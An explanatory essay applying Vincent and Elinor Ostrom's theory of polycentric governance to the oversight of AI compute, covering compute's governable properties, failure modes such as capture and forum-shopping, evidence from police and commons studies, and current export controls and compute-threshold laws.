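# Polycentric Governance and the Oversight of AI Compute

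## What is polycentric governance, and why apply it to AI compute?

In polycentric governance, several formally independent authorities with overlapping powers govern the same matter and adjust to one another under some shared rules. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the idea from 1961. They first studied American metropolitan areas, where many separate governments serve one city and its suburbs, and later fisheries, forests and irrigation systems.

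AI compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that hold them, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several governments have recently begun to track or restrict it. Researchers who favour such oversight have warned that this oversight could put a great deal of power in few hands. Dividing it among several bodies is a possible but contested remedy.

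### What makes AI compute governable

To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Each use of the finished model requires further computation. Training and use both consist of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale, which developers do on clusters of thousands of chips wired together.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and pass it on, but a chip is a physical object that can be in only one place. The paper lists four properties that make compute convenient to govern: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, its quantity is easy to measure, and few firms make it.

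Large computing clusters are easier to detect than small ones because they draw far more power. OpenAI's computing capacity reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates with the power needs of roughly 1.5 million American homes. Some proposals would also cover much smaller clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require monitoring of every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of computing capacity. An overseer could therefore use satellite images and electricity records to find the sites where companies train the largest models, but would probably need sales records or inspections to find the rest.

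Outsiders can also count chips, but only roughly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI, a research group, calculated from financial reports and analysts' estimates. The margins are wide for single developers. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's use in December 2025 at between 1.0 and 2.5 million. A regulator with a right to demand records could count more accurately, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that policies in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that no covert, dangerous project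 was under way if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were being used for something else.

Withholding chips works because so few firms can supply them. Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by five companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, and that Nvidia's alone provide most of it. Since October 2022, the United States has exploited this concentration by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and it has extended the controls to chipmaking machines. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

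None of these properties is permanent. Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors on the 2024 report concede in a summary of it, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability, and that some powerful systems need relatively little. AlphaFold 2, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. Ansari adds that chips able to meter or prove their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread, and that by then chip manufacture may no longer be concentrated enough for anyone to impose them.

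### Three uses of compute oversight, and a worry

Compute oversight means seeing who has AI compute and what they use it for, deciding who may have it, and using it to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues call these visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the ability to track who develops and uses advanced AI. A government might keep a register of chips, or require cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, to verify the identity of large customers, much as banks must. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. A government could do this mildly by subsidising computing time for universities, or drastically by keeping a reserve of chips that officials could release or hold back to change the pace of AI development. Enforcement is the ability to secure compliance with the rules. Export controls already do this bluntly. A more selective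 method would be to limit how many other chips each chip can connect to at high speed, so that its owner could not assemble a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

The worry follows from the same properties that make compute governable. If few firms make the chips, and an overseer can withhold them, then whoever controls the overseer has a large influence over who may build advanced AI. Proponents of compute oversight raised this themselves. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation and concentration of power among its risks. Heim and colleagues write that oversight could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, that companies might try to capture the regulator, and that officials would have more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour. They also note that several of the 2024 report's authors worked at OpenAI, and they call the resulting suspicion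 healthy.

Their safeguards include legal limits on what a regulator may ask for, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors general, advisory boards and court review. Apart from the courts, these are mostly checks within or alongside a single regulator. Ansari, who also counts capture by incumbent firms or governments among the dangers, mentions sharing enforcement among jurisdictions as a different kind of answer. The Ostroms' work is relevant here because they spent four decades studying what happens when no single body is in charge.

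### The Ostroms' definitions

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disagreed with reformers who saw chaos and duplication in the many governments of each American metropolitan area and wanted to merge them into one. The three thought these governments might already work as a system. Their definition of polycentric governance, which Tufts University's *Polycentrism* reproduces, requires many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. These centres must also take each other into account when competing, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts. If the resulting behaviour is coherent and predictable, the centres can be called a system.

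Vincent Ostrom returned to the definition in *Polycentricity* (1972), where he wrote that the 1961 paper had seriously neglected the role of rules. He drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom he credited with first using the term, for the idea that independent elements adjust to one another "within a general system of rules". In a monocentric system, he wrote, a single office or body holds the final power to make, enforce and alter legal relationships, whereas in a polycentric system many officials and bodies each hold a limited and fairly autonomous share of that power, and none has final authority over the use of force. They stay independent because each can use a veto to limit what the others do.

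Elinor Ostrom's account of polycentric governance is the broadest. In an interview with Aligica in *Rethinking Institutional Analysis* (2003), she described a system in which citizens can organise several governing authorities, as well as private arrangements, at different scales. Each unit makes and enforces rules within a limited scope and area. Some units are general-purpose governments and others are highly specialised. Smaller units sit inside larger ones that provide courts and civil rights. She added that nothing guarantees such a system will find the best rules.

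Elinor Ostrom's wording matters for AI compute because it includes industry associations and civil-society groups as well as states. Vincent Ostrom's 1972 wording is harder to satisfy because it calls for general rules. Within a country, a constitution and courts can supply these rules, but no comparable body of enforceable law covers the United States, China and the European Union together. The Ostroms arguably never required a world government, but Vincent Ostrom did require rules that the participants themselves have reason to enforce, and he did not claim that this condition would be met everywhere.

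### Eight dimensions

Later scholars kept the core idea. Aligica and Tarko's *Polycentricity* still defines polycentricity as many decision centres with limited, autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules. *An Introduction to Polycentricity and Governance* (Stephan, Marshall and McGinnis, 2019) splits the idea into eight dimensions, which make it easier to compare arrangements. The illustrations below are simplified, and some are hypothetical.

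| Dimension | Illustration from AI compute |
|---|---|
| Several decision centres | An export-control office, a cloud company and a safety institute each decide something about the same cluster. |
| Independence of each centre, in law or in practice | European regulators can open an inquiry without permission from Washington. |
| Overlapping jurisdictions | An American company runs a data centre in Asia, and both the host country and the United States have a legal hold on it. |
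| Mutual adjustment | One country tightens its chip licences after a neighbour uncovers smuggling. |
| Low costs of entry and exit | A small research group starts publishing estimates of who owns which chips. |
| An overarching system of rules | All the overseers use one agreed measure of a chip's performance. |
| Emergent patterns of behaviour and outcomes | Cloud companies in several countries come to ask large customers the same questions, though nobody ordered them to. |
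| Effective coordination at every scale | National inspectors refer a cluster that spans two borders to a joint body. |

AI compute meets some of these criteria better than others. Overlapping authority is already common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and Nie, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and concluded that hosting a data centre does not guarantee a country control over it if a foreign company runs it, because that company also answers to its own government. AI compute does less well on ease of entry. Almost anyone can publish estimates, but a body that wants to inspect chips or stop their delivery needs either legal powers or the cooperation of a few firms.

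### Fragmentation, federalism and the ownership of chips

Fragmentation means only that many authorities deal with one subject, whether or not they take account of one another. Two licensing offices that never share records of the applicants they refuse are fragmented. They move towards polycentric governance if they share those records, respond to each other's refusals and have some procedure for settling disputes. Vincent Ostrom did not expect every polycentric system to perform well, and he set out three conditions for efficiency: each unit should match the scale of the problem it handles, the units should cooperate where all of them gain, and there should be some further arrangement for resolving their conflicts.

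Federalism is a narrower idea than polycentricity. Vincent Ostrom regarded the American constitution, with its states and separated powers, as a case of polycentricity, but he found the same pattern in markets and the legal profession, where no constitution divides territory between levels of government. Decentralisation differs from polycentricity because the centre can take back the authority it delegates, as Allen (2013) explains in *A Role for Cooperatives in Managing and Governing Common Pool Resources*. A national chip regulator with ten regional offices is thus still one authority. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom warned that a local elite may dominate a small independent body and write the rules to suit itself. She also wanted larger units to protect people's rights and to step in when the smaller ones failed.

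The number of overseers is also separate from the number of owners. If a million people each owned a few AI chips, but one ministry licensed every use of them, oversight would be monocentric. Five companies can own most of the world's AI compute while several independent bodies oversee them. Ownership can still affect oversight, since a few very rich owners can lobby more effectively than many small ones. But spreading chips among more owners is a market policy and doesn't determine who makes the rules. The owners of chips also aren't always the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of the hardware they use.

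### Four ways for oversight to fail

Capture occurs when an oversight body comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of those who run it, instead of its public purpose. Suppose a licensing office recruits its inspectors from the three largest cloud companies, and most of the inspectors expect to go back. The office then writes a reporting rule that only those three companies can afford to follow.

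Forum-shopping is choosing, leaving or creating an oversight body to get a more favourable decision. For example, a developer that fails to get permission for a training run in one country might set up a subsidiary in another and rent the same number of chips there under a more lenient regulator.

A gap is an activity that no authority covers, or that each authority leaves to another. For example, a developer could divide one training run among cloud companies in three countries. If each portion is below the size that the local company must report, no regulator learns of the full run.

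Deadlock is the failure to take a justified action because a party whose consent is required withholds it. For example, five states might agree by treaty to shut down a dangerous cluster only if all five consent. Good evidence that a cluster is dangerous then emerges, but the state hosting it refuses to consent.

The dispute is over whether dividing compute oversight among national, industry and civil-society bodies protects it from capture or mainly produces the other three failures. A calculation in Elinor Ostrom's essay shows why intelligent people can disagree about this. She imagined a coast whose fisheries fall under three independent authorities, each with a one-in-ten chance of adopting a bad rule. The chance that all three adopt bad rules is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand (the printed essay gives one in a hundred). Her example assumes that the fisheries are fairly separate,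 so that a bad rule in one harbour does not empty the next.

AI compute may not be separable in that way, since a dangerous model trained under one lax overseer can do harm everywhere. Suppose each of three overseers has an independent one-in-ten chance of being captured. If a developer needs approval from all three, capture lets a dangerous project through only if all three are captured, which is again one chance in a thousand. If approval from any one is enough, the chance is 1 − (9/10)³, or about 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single overseer. If all three must agree to shut a project down, one captured overseer can block the shutdown, so the risk is again about 27 per cent.

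These results also assume that the overseers fail independently. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes structural polycentricity, the spread of authority over several centres, from behavioural diversity, the extent to which those centres decide differently in similar situations. The paper mainly concerns centres run by language models, which may all respond to an incentive in the same way, but human regulators who hire from the same firms and rely on the same technical advice could do so too. If the three overseers always failed together, the risk would return to one in ten under each of these rules, and dividing the oversight would make no difference.

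## What did the Ostroms find, and does it carry over to AI compute?

The Ostroms' work on fisheries and irrigation is better known than their studies of city services such as policing, but AI compute has more in common with policing.

### The case for many governments

Reformers, including the scholar Luther Gulick, expected a single metropolitan government to be more efficient and to end conflicts between neighbouring jurisdictions. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that the number of governments could not settle the matter. They wrote that whether the many governments worked as a system was "an empirical question in particular cases".

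They argued that any single boundary will be too large for some services and too small for others, because a playground serves a few streets and an aqueduct serves a whole region. If an area has governments of several sizes, a suburb can run a service itself, buy it from a larger neighbour or join with others to provide it. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023), a review of the later evidence, stresses that in the 1961 paper, towns were expected both to compete in offering good services and to collaborate or consolidate where that improved them.

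Elinor Ostrom (2009) stated the assumptions behind this reasoning in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*. People in a small district tend to want more similar things than people across a whole metropolis. People who live among several jurisdictions can compare how each handles a problem. Suppliers who must compete for contracts are more likely to look for better methods. She compared this to markets, which lose their expected efficiency if all the firms merge into a monopoly.

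The 1961 paper was theoretical and tested none of this. The first evidence came from studies of California's water industry. Elinor Ostrom studied a coastal groundwater basin where private companies and city utilities were pumping out so much water that seawater was seeping in. The pumpers met every month in a private association, went to court against one another, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters to create a special district to replenish the basin. No single body directed all this, although the pumpers relied on courts and a legislature they did not control.

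### The police studies

In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones because they expected economies of scale. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis by comparing departments of different sizes that served similar neighbourhoods, so that small departments would not look better just because they policed quieter suburbs. Other researchers repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) reported that she and her colleagues had never found a large department covering many neighbourhoods that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area in direct services to residents.

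A further study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, although critics had assumed that having many departments meant duplicated effort. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments also produced more with the same resources than the most efficient ones in areas with few.

Support services showed the opposite pattern. Metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers handled radio communication and laboratory analysis of evidence. A plausible explanation is that patrol officers benefit from knowing their streets, whereas a laboratory needs expensive equipment and enough cases to keep it busy.

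These studies are good evidence that having many authorities need not lead to chaos. They are much weaker evidence that many authorities resist capture, because the researchers measured efficiency and the quality of service. The finding about duplication even counts against that claim, because the departments mostly divided the work among themselves. A check against capture requires overlap, so that a second body can examine the same cluster of chips as the first and reach a different conclusion.

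### Fisheries, canals and the eight principles

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder gains the full value of an extra cow and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could save a shared resource. Elinor Ostrom objected that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, and that real users often make rules.

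Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people from using and where whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. Her team screened more than 500 published case studies and found enough detail to compare 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Edella Schlager found that 33 of the fishing groups had their own informal rules about who could fish where and how, while the other 11 had no organisation. Shui Yan Tang found high performance in 18 of 25 irrigation systems managed by farmers and in seven of 12 managed by government agencies. (Ostrom later gave the figure for agency-managed systems as 40 per cent, but seven of 12 is 58 per cent.) The samples are small and contain only cases that a scholar had already chosen to write up.

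Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker ran a cleaner test in the laboratory. They gave tokens to groups of eight players, who could put them into a market with a fixed return or into a shared one. Each player received a share of the shared market's output equal to their share of the tokens in it. Adding a token therefore raised a player's own share, while overuse reduced earnings for all eight. The group earned the most if it put a total of 36 tokens into the shared market. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in eight each, or 64 in total, and players who could not talk to one another put in even more. When players could talk, they overused the shared market less and earned more, although nothing forced them to keep their promises.

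Elinor Ostrom hoped to find specific rules that successful communities shared, but she gave up because there were too many rules. The case studies described 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do, such as when, where and how much they could harvest. She then looked for general features that long-lived systems had and failed ones lacked, and in 1990 she published eight, which she called design principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later examined over 100 studies that had tested these principles. Two-thirds of those studies confirmed that robust systems had most of the features and failed systems did not.

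The evidence for monitoring is particularly strong. Ostrom reports a study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, which found that regular monitoring by the group mattered more for the condition of the forest than how well members trusted and knew one another, how much they depended on the forest, or whether they had a formal organisation. Forests where users regularly watched for rule-breaking and punished it were in better condition whether or not the group was close-knit.

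### What Elinor Ostrom expected to go wrong

Elinor Ostrom's two papers on climate change come closest to the problem of AI compute, because the harm from climate change crosses every border. In both she argued that governments should not simply wait for a global treaty, since cities, firms and households could cut emissions immediately and learn from one another's attempts. The 2009 paper lists leakage, inconsistent policies, free riding and inadequate certification as risks of this approach, and the 2010 paper adds gaming the system.

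Leakage means that an activity moves instead of stopping. A chemical firm that faces strict limits in Europe may make its product in a developing country. Limits on logging in one forest may raise timber prices and so encourage felling elsewhere. Inconsistent policies hurt firms that develop cleaner technology, because too few places may have rules that suit it. Free riders benefit from other people's cuts but make none themselves.

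Her evidence on certification and gaming came from the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty that let rich countries buy credits for emissions cuts in poorer ones. An evaluation of 93 randomly chosen projects found that, in most cases, the consultants who validated the cuts lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. Factories earned so much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, that manufacturers began making the gas in order to destroy it. Buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for these credits, while getting rid of the gas would have cost about €100 million.

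A single global treaty created this scheme, and Ostrom used it to argue that large authorities also make mistakes. But whoever certifies how companies use AI chips will need more expertise and time than those consultants had, however powers are divided.

Elinor Ostrom's case for acting without a treaty relied on two features of climate change. First, partial efforts add up. A city that cuts its emissions by a tenth slows warming very slightly, provided the emissions do not move elsewhere. Second, those who act get something back, such as cleaner air or lower energy bills. Both features are weaker for AI compute. If strict countries oversee half the world's chips, a developer who wants to avoid oversight can use the other half, so the risk may fall by much less than half. A country that inspects its own data centres gains some security, but much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

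### The record since

Baldwin and colleagues found 179 empirical articles on polycentric governance published between 2006 and 2020, and examined 112 of them closely. Water and climate were the most common topics. One of the four reviewers, Michael McGinnis, works at Indiana University, where the Ostroms built their research programme, so the review is unlikely to be hostile to their ideas. The reviewers found many cases in which polycentric arrangements helped people to use resources sustainably or adapt to change, often provided that the various bodies had effective ways to coordinate. In other cases the arrangements were ineffective or made matters worse.

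At least a dozen of the studies linked polycentric governance to higher coordination costs. At least eight found weak accountability, and at least seven pointed to the exclusion of marginalised groups. At least four found that powerful actors could manipulate the system for private gain, while at least two discussed the possibility that polycentric governance had helped prevent such capture by aligning different interests. These counts are weak evidence for or against polycentric governance, because researchers choose cases that interest them and only 33 of the articles stated in advance a hypothesis that a case could refute. The reviewers tried to compare the cases systematically but gave up because so few articles clearly defined what they were measuring.

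Most of the studies also covered two years or less. This is a serious weakness for studying capture, which probably builds up over many years as officials and firms come to depend on each other. The few longer studies suggest that the same structure can improve or decay. Biddle and Baehler compared the water systems of New York City and Flint, Michigan, which operate under the same American arrangement of federal, state and local powers. New York's has been an international model for decades, while Flint's became notorious in the mid-2010s for repeated errors and neglect. The conduct of political leaders over time explains much of the difference. Another comparison found that Maine's lobster fishers could change their rules in response to results, while those in Nova Scotia had less opportunity to do so, and governance there declined.

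The research does not show whether polycentric governance generally works better than a single authority. It gives better guidance on which conditions help, and whether those conditions hold depends partly on what is being governed.

### What kind of good is AI compute?

The Ostroms sorted goods by how hard it is to exclude people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. The table uses their four categories and adds AI chips and protection from chip misuse.

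| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater | Public goods: national defence, a safe neighbourhood, protection from the misuse of AI |
| **Easy to exclude people** | Private goods: food, clothing, AI chips | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

An AI chip is mostly a private good. While one company runs a job on it, nobody else can use that capacity, and the owner can keep others out with a locked door and a password. Protection from harmful uses of the chip is a public good. If overseers stop a developer from building a dangerous model, everyone is safer, including people in countries that contributed nothing to the oversight.

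Compute oversight is therefore more like policing than like running a fishery, and the police studies suggest how to divide the work. Checking who rents a cluster, or inspecting a data centre, resembles patrol work because it is done better by people who know the local firms, sites and laws. Testing chips for tampering resembles the work of a crime laboratory, so a few well-equipped centres could serve many regulators. However, regulators who all rely on one laboratory will share its mistakes, and a company that captures the laboratory will gain some influence over all of them.

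The comparison with policing fails when harm falls outside the regulator's jurisdiction. When a small town runs a bad police force, most of the harm falls on the town, and its residents can complain, vote or move. People harmed by lax oversight of a data centre may live on another continent, where they cannot vote out the regulator and may not know it exists.

### The argument that compute is a commons

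Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI has more in common with the fisheries. He divides AI into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and asks which of Elinor Ostrom's eight principles an institution applies to each. He holds that every layer is a commons in some respect that matters for governance, because one party's use can leave less for others. Time on a supercomputer is an example.

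He also points to institutions that already pool computing power. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and the European Union's EuroHPC provide publicly funded capacity to many users, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained large language models on publicly granted supercomputers. In his account, a resource is a commons if a group holds the decision rights together, and how easily an owner could exclude others affects only how hard the commons is to sustain.

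Scarcity alone does not make compute a commons, just as food is not a commons even though one person's meal leaves less for others. Elinor Ostrom's category also requires that exclusion be difficult, and Garrido-Merchán includes this condition in his definition of a common-pool resource. His point about decision rights is better. Ostrom too separated the nature of a resource from who owns it, and a group can certainly own chips together. The members of a shared research cluster need to decide who may apply, how to ration time and what to do about those who exceed their share, and her principles are a sensible guide to these decisions.

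But rationing solves overuse, which is not the main worry about AI compute. The members of a cluster could share it fairly and still train a model that harms everyone else. Public pools also hold only a small share of the world's AI compute. A few companies own most of it, and Garrido-Merchán lists the compute bottleneck among the limits on his project.

Makridis and Ammons (2025), in *Governing the large language model commons*, apply Elinor Ostrom's ideas to training data, the text and images from which models learn. They argue that people have less reason to create good material if any developer can use it without paying. They propose recording ownership in non-fungible tokens, which are unique entries on a shared digital ledger, but acknowledge that enforcement is a major gap. For compute, by contrast, enforcement is easier because suppliers can withhold chips, and the harder problem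 is restraining whoever controls compute.

### The principles applied

Elinor Ostrom derived her principles from communities that govern themselves, so the principles need some adapting to apply to AI compute. In the table, the "users" are the companies that own or rent large numbers of AI chips.

| Design principle | Position in AI compute | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Overseers can count chips and identify large users, but the effects of a trained model cross any boundary. | Partly |
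| Rules that suit local conditions and match costs to benefits | Developers and their investors collect much of the gain, while outsiders carry much of the risk. | Mostly not |
| Most of those affected can help to change the rules | The rules matter to almost everyone, but few people have any say in them. | No |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Regulators depend on developers' own figures. | Yes, but this is a weakness |
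| Penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences | Small fines suit late or careless reports. They do not suit a single project that could do lasting damage. | Partly |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | National courts can settle some disputes, though seldom quickly. No court can bind both the United States and China on the matter. | Only within countries |
| Government respect for the users' right to make rules | Companies already write many of their own safety rules. | Yes, but they need it less |
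| Several nested layers for larger systems | National authorities exist, but the layer above them has little power. | Partly |

The most important difference between fisheries and AI compute is who suffers when the rules fail. Fishers who overfish lose their own livelihood, so they have good reason to keep the rules strict, and it makes sense for them to write the rules, choose the monitors and keep the government at a distance. AI developers would share in a catastrophe, but they also gain from getting ahead of their rivals, and many lesser harms would fall entirely on others. If governments gave chip-owning companies the powers that Elinor Ostrom found in successful fishing communities, the result would closely resemble regulatory capture. The principles about participation and monitoring make sense for AI compute only if "those affected" includes the public, but the public is far too large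 to meet, talk and watch itself as a village does.

The small number of companies is partly an advantage. Ostrom found that cooperation depends heavily on whether people can earn a reputation for keeping their word, which is easier among a dozen firms than among a million. But a few firms can also agree on rules that mainly keep newcomers out. They are also less equal than the members of a fishing village. A developer with billions of dollars of chips can ignore a reprimand from its peers, and its home government may protect it as a strategic asset.

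Secrecy is another obstacle. The forest study found that regular monitoring mattered more than trust. Monitoring works in a forest because neighbours can see a felled tree, but outsiders cannot see what a data centre is computing. Companies have commercial reasons to hide their training methods, and governments have military reasons to hide some projects. Developers who know so little about their rivals are somewhat like the laboratory players who could not talk to each other and did even worse than game theory predicted.

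Finally, the Ostroms' approach relies on people learning from mistakes. Ostrom wrote that learning cannot occur without trial and error. A town that chooses a poor method of policing can copy a better one from its neighbour the next year. This works for many rules about AI compute, such as those setting the format in which cloud companies report information about their customers. It works less well where one mistake could be irreversible, for instance if a country allowed a training run that produced a dangerous model and somebody copied the model abroad.

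A central authority can make irreversible mistakes too. Elinor Ostrom gives the example of Newfoundland, where cod fishers warned in the late 1980s that the stock was close to collapse. The Canadian government assured doubters that its model of how fast the cod reproduced was correct, but scientists later found it to be flawed. The stock collapsed in 1992. The fishers had the right information but no power over the quotas. A second official body with access to the data and the authority to challenge the forecast might have made their warning harder to dismiss.

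## Who holds a check on AI compute today?

Governments on three continents, a few dozen companies and several research groups can each monitor AI compute or delay some part of it. Few of them can delay the US Commerce Department's decisions about where most advanced AI chips may go.

### How American rules reach chips made abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence to export listed goods, software or technology, and can refuse to grant it. For AI chips it relies mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the controls cover chips that score 4,800 or more, and chips that score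 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

Many of these chips never enter the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan, and the buyer may be in the Gulf. The United States claims authority over them through its foreign direct product rules, which set two tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* defines a direct product as the immediate product of using some technology or software. A chip meets the first test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as a design program, or if the main equipment in the factory that made it is such a product. Nearly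 all advanced chips meet this test, because nearly every factory that can produce them uses some American machines or software. The second test concerns where the chip is going or who will receive it. If a chip meets both, American export rules apply as if it had been made in the United States.

The second test has also become easier to meet. The rule for advanced chips used to apply only to listed groups of countries, but the Biden administration extended it to the whole world in January 2025. The Trump administration kept that scope in its November 2026 chip rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

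Foreign companies do some of the checking. Under a January 2025 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and the firms that package the chips must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Showing this is harder if the US government has not approved the chip's designer. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, therefore vets its customers under American rules. If it refused, it could lose the American machines, parts and software that its factories need.

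### The countries that host the chip and equipment makers

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let it ship one to China. Japan, whose companies supply many other machines and chemicals, began requiring licenses to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and in June 2025 Taiwan began requiring permits for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

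Each of these governments has its own licensing law and could block a sale that the United States approves, but would find it much harder to allow one that the United States forbids. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes, and restricted high-bandwidth memory. It exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls, but not equipment from Taiwan or South Korea. A government could thus keep control of its own exports by adopting rules close to the American ones.

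The Dutch case also shows some adjustment between governments. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over from the United States the export licensing of two older ASML machine models. This gave ASML a regulator in its home country and kept the machines under export control.

China depends far less on American consent. It can refuse to buy American chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. It can also withhold materials. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023 and for several rare earths since April 2025, and it produces most of the world's supply of these materials. In October 2025 it announced rules covering foreign-made goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them a month later. The rules resembled the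 American foreign direct product rules, and China may well have copied the idea.

### Compute thresholds in law

Export controls depend on a chip's speed. The European Union and two American states instead count the total floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Threshold | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations: the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | Duties from 2 August 2025; the European Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
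| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with a similar revenue test | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s need about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations and about ten months to reach the American figure of 10²⁶. The federal government no longer has a threshold of its own. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

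The European law gives its regulator the most power. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine the model, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. The Court of Justice can review these decisions.

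The Commission still depends heavily on developers for information. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and attributed this partly to uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers.

The state laws mostly concern disclosure. Large developers in California must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Neither California nor New York can use its law to refuse permission for a training run or a release.

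### Federal override of the state laws

The American constitution lets Congress override state laws, and several AI companies have asked for a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve something similar by executive order. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute that would override such laws.

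Only Congress or a court can override a state law; an executive order can't. In August 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was still urging Congress to start work on a statute for the most capable models. California can therefore enforce its threshold, but a majority in Congress and a willing president could override it at any time.

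The December order's plan for a federal statute would have made an exception for state laws on AI compute and data-centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms of permitting. A state or county can still stop a data centre by refusing a building permit or a grid connection, although the developer may build it elsewhere.

### Companies, evaluators and researchers

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many they use and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. Nvidia decides which customers to supply first when chips are scarce. Both kinds of company have strong commercial power, but they need government permission for much of their foreign business.

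Outside evaluators test the finished models. Before releasing its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spend thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of the testers could have blocked the release, and they mostly work on terms that developers negotiate. Researchers who track data centres, such as Epoch AI, don't need such terms, but they can't see what the chips are computing.

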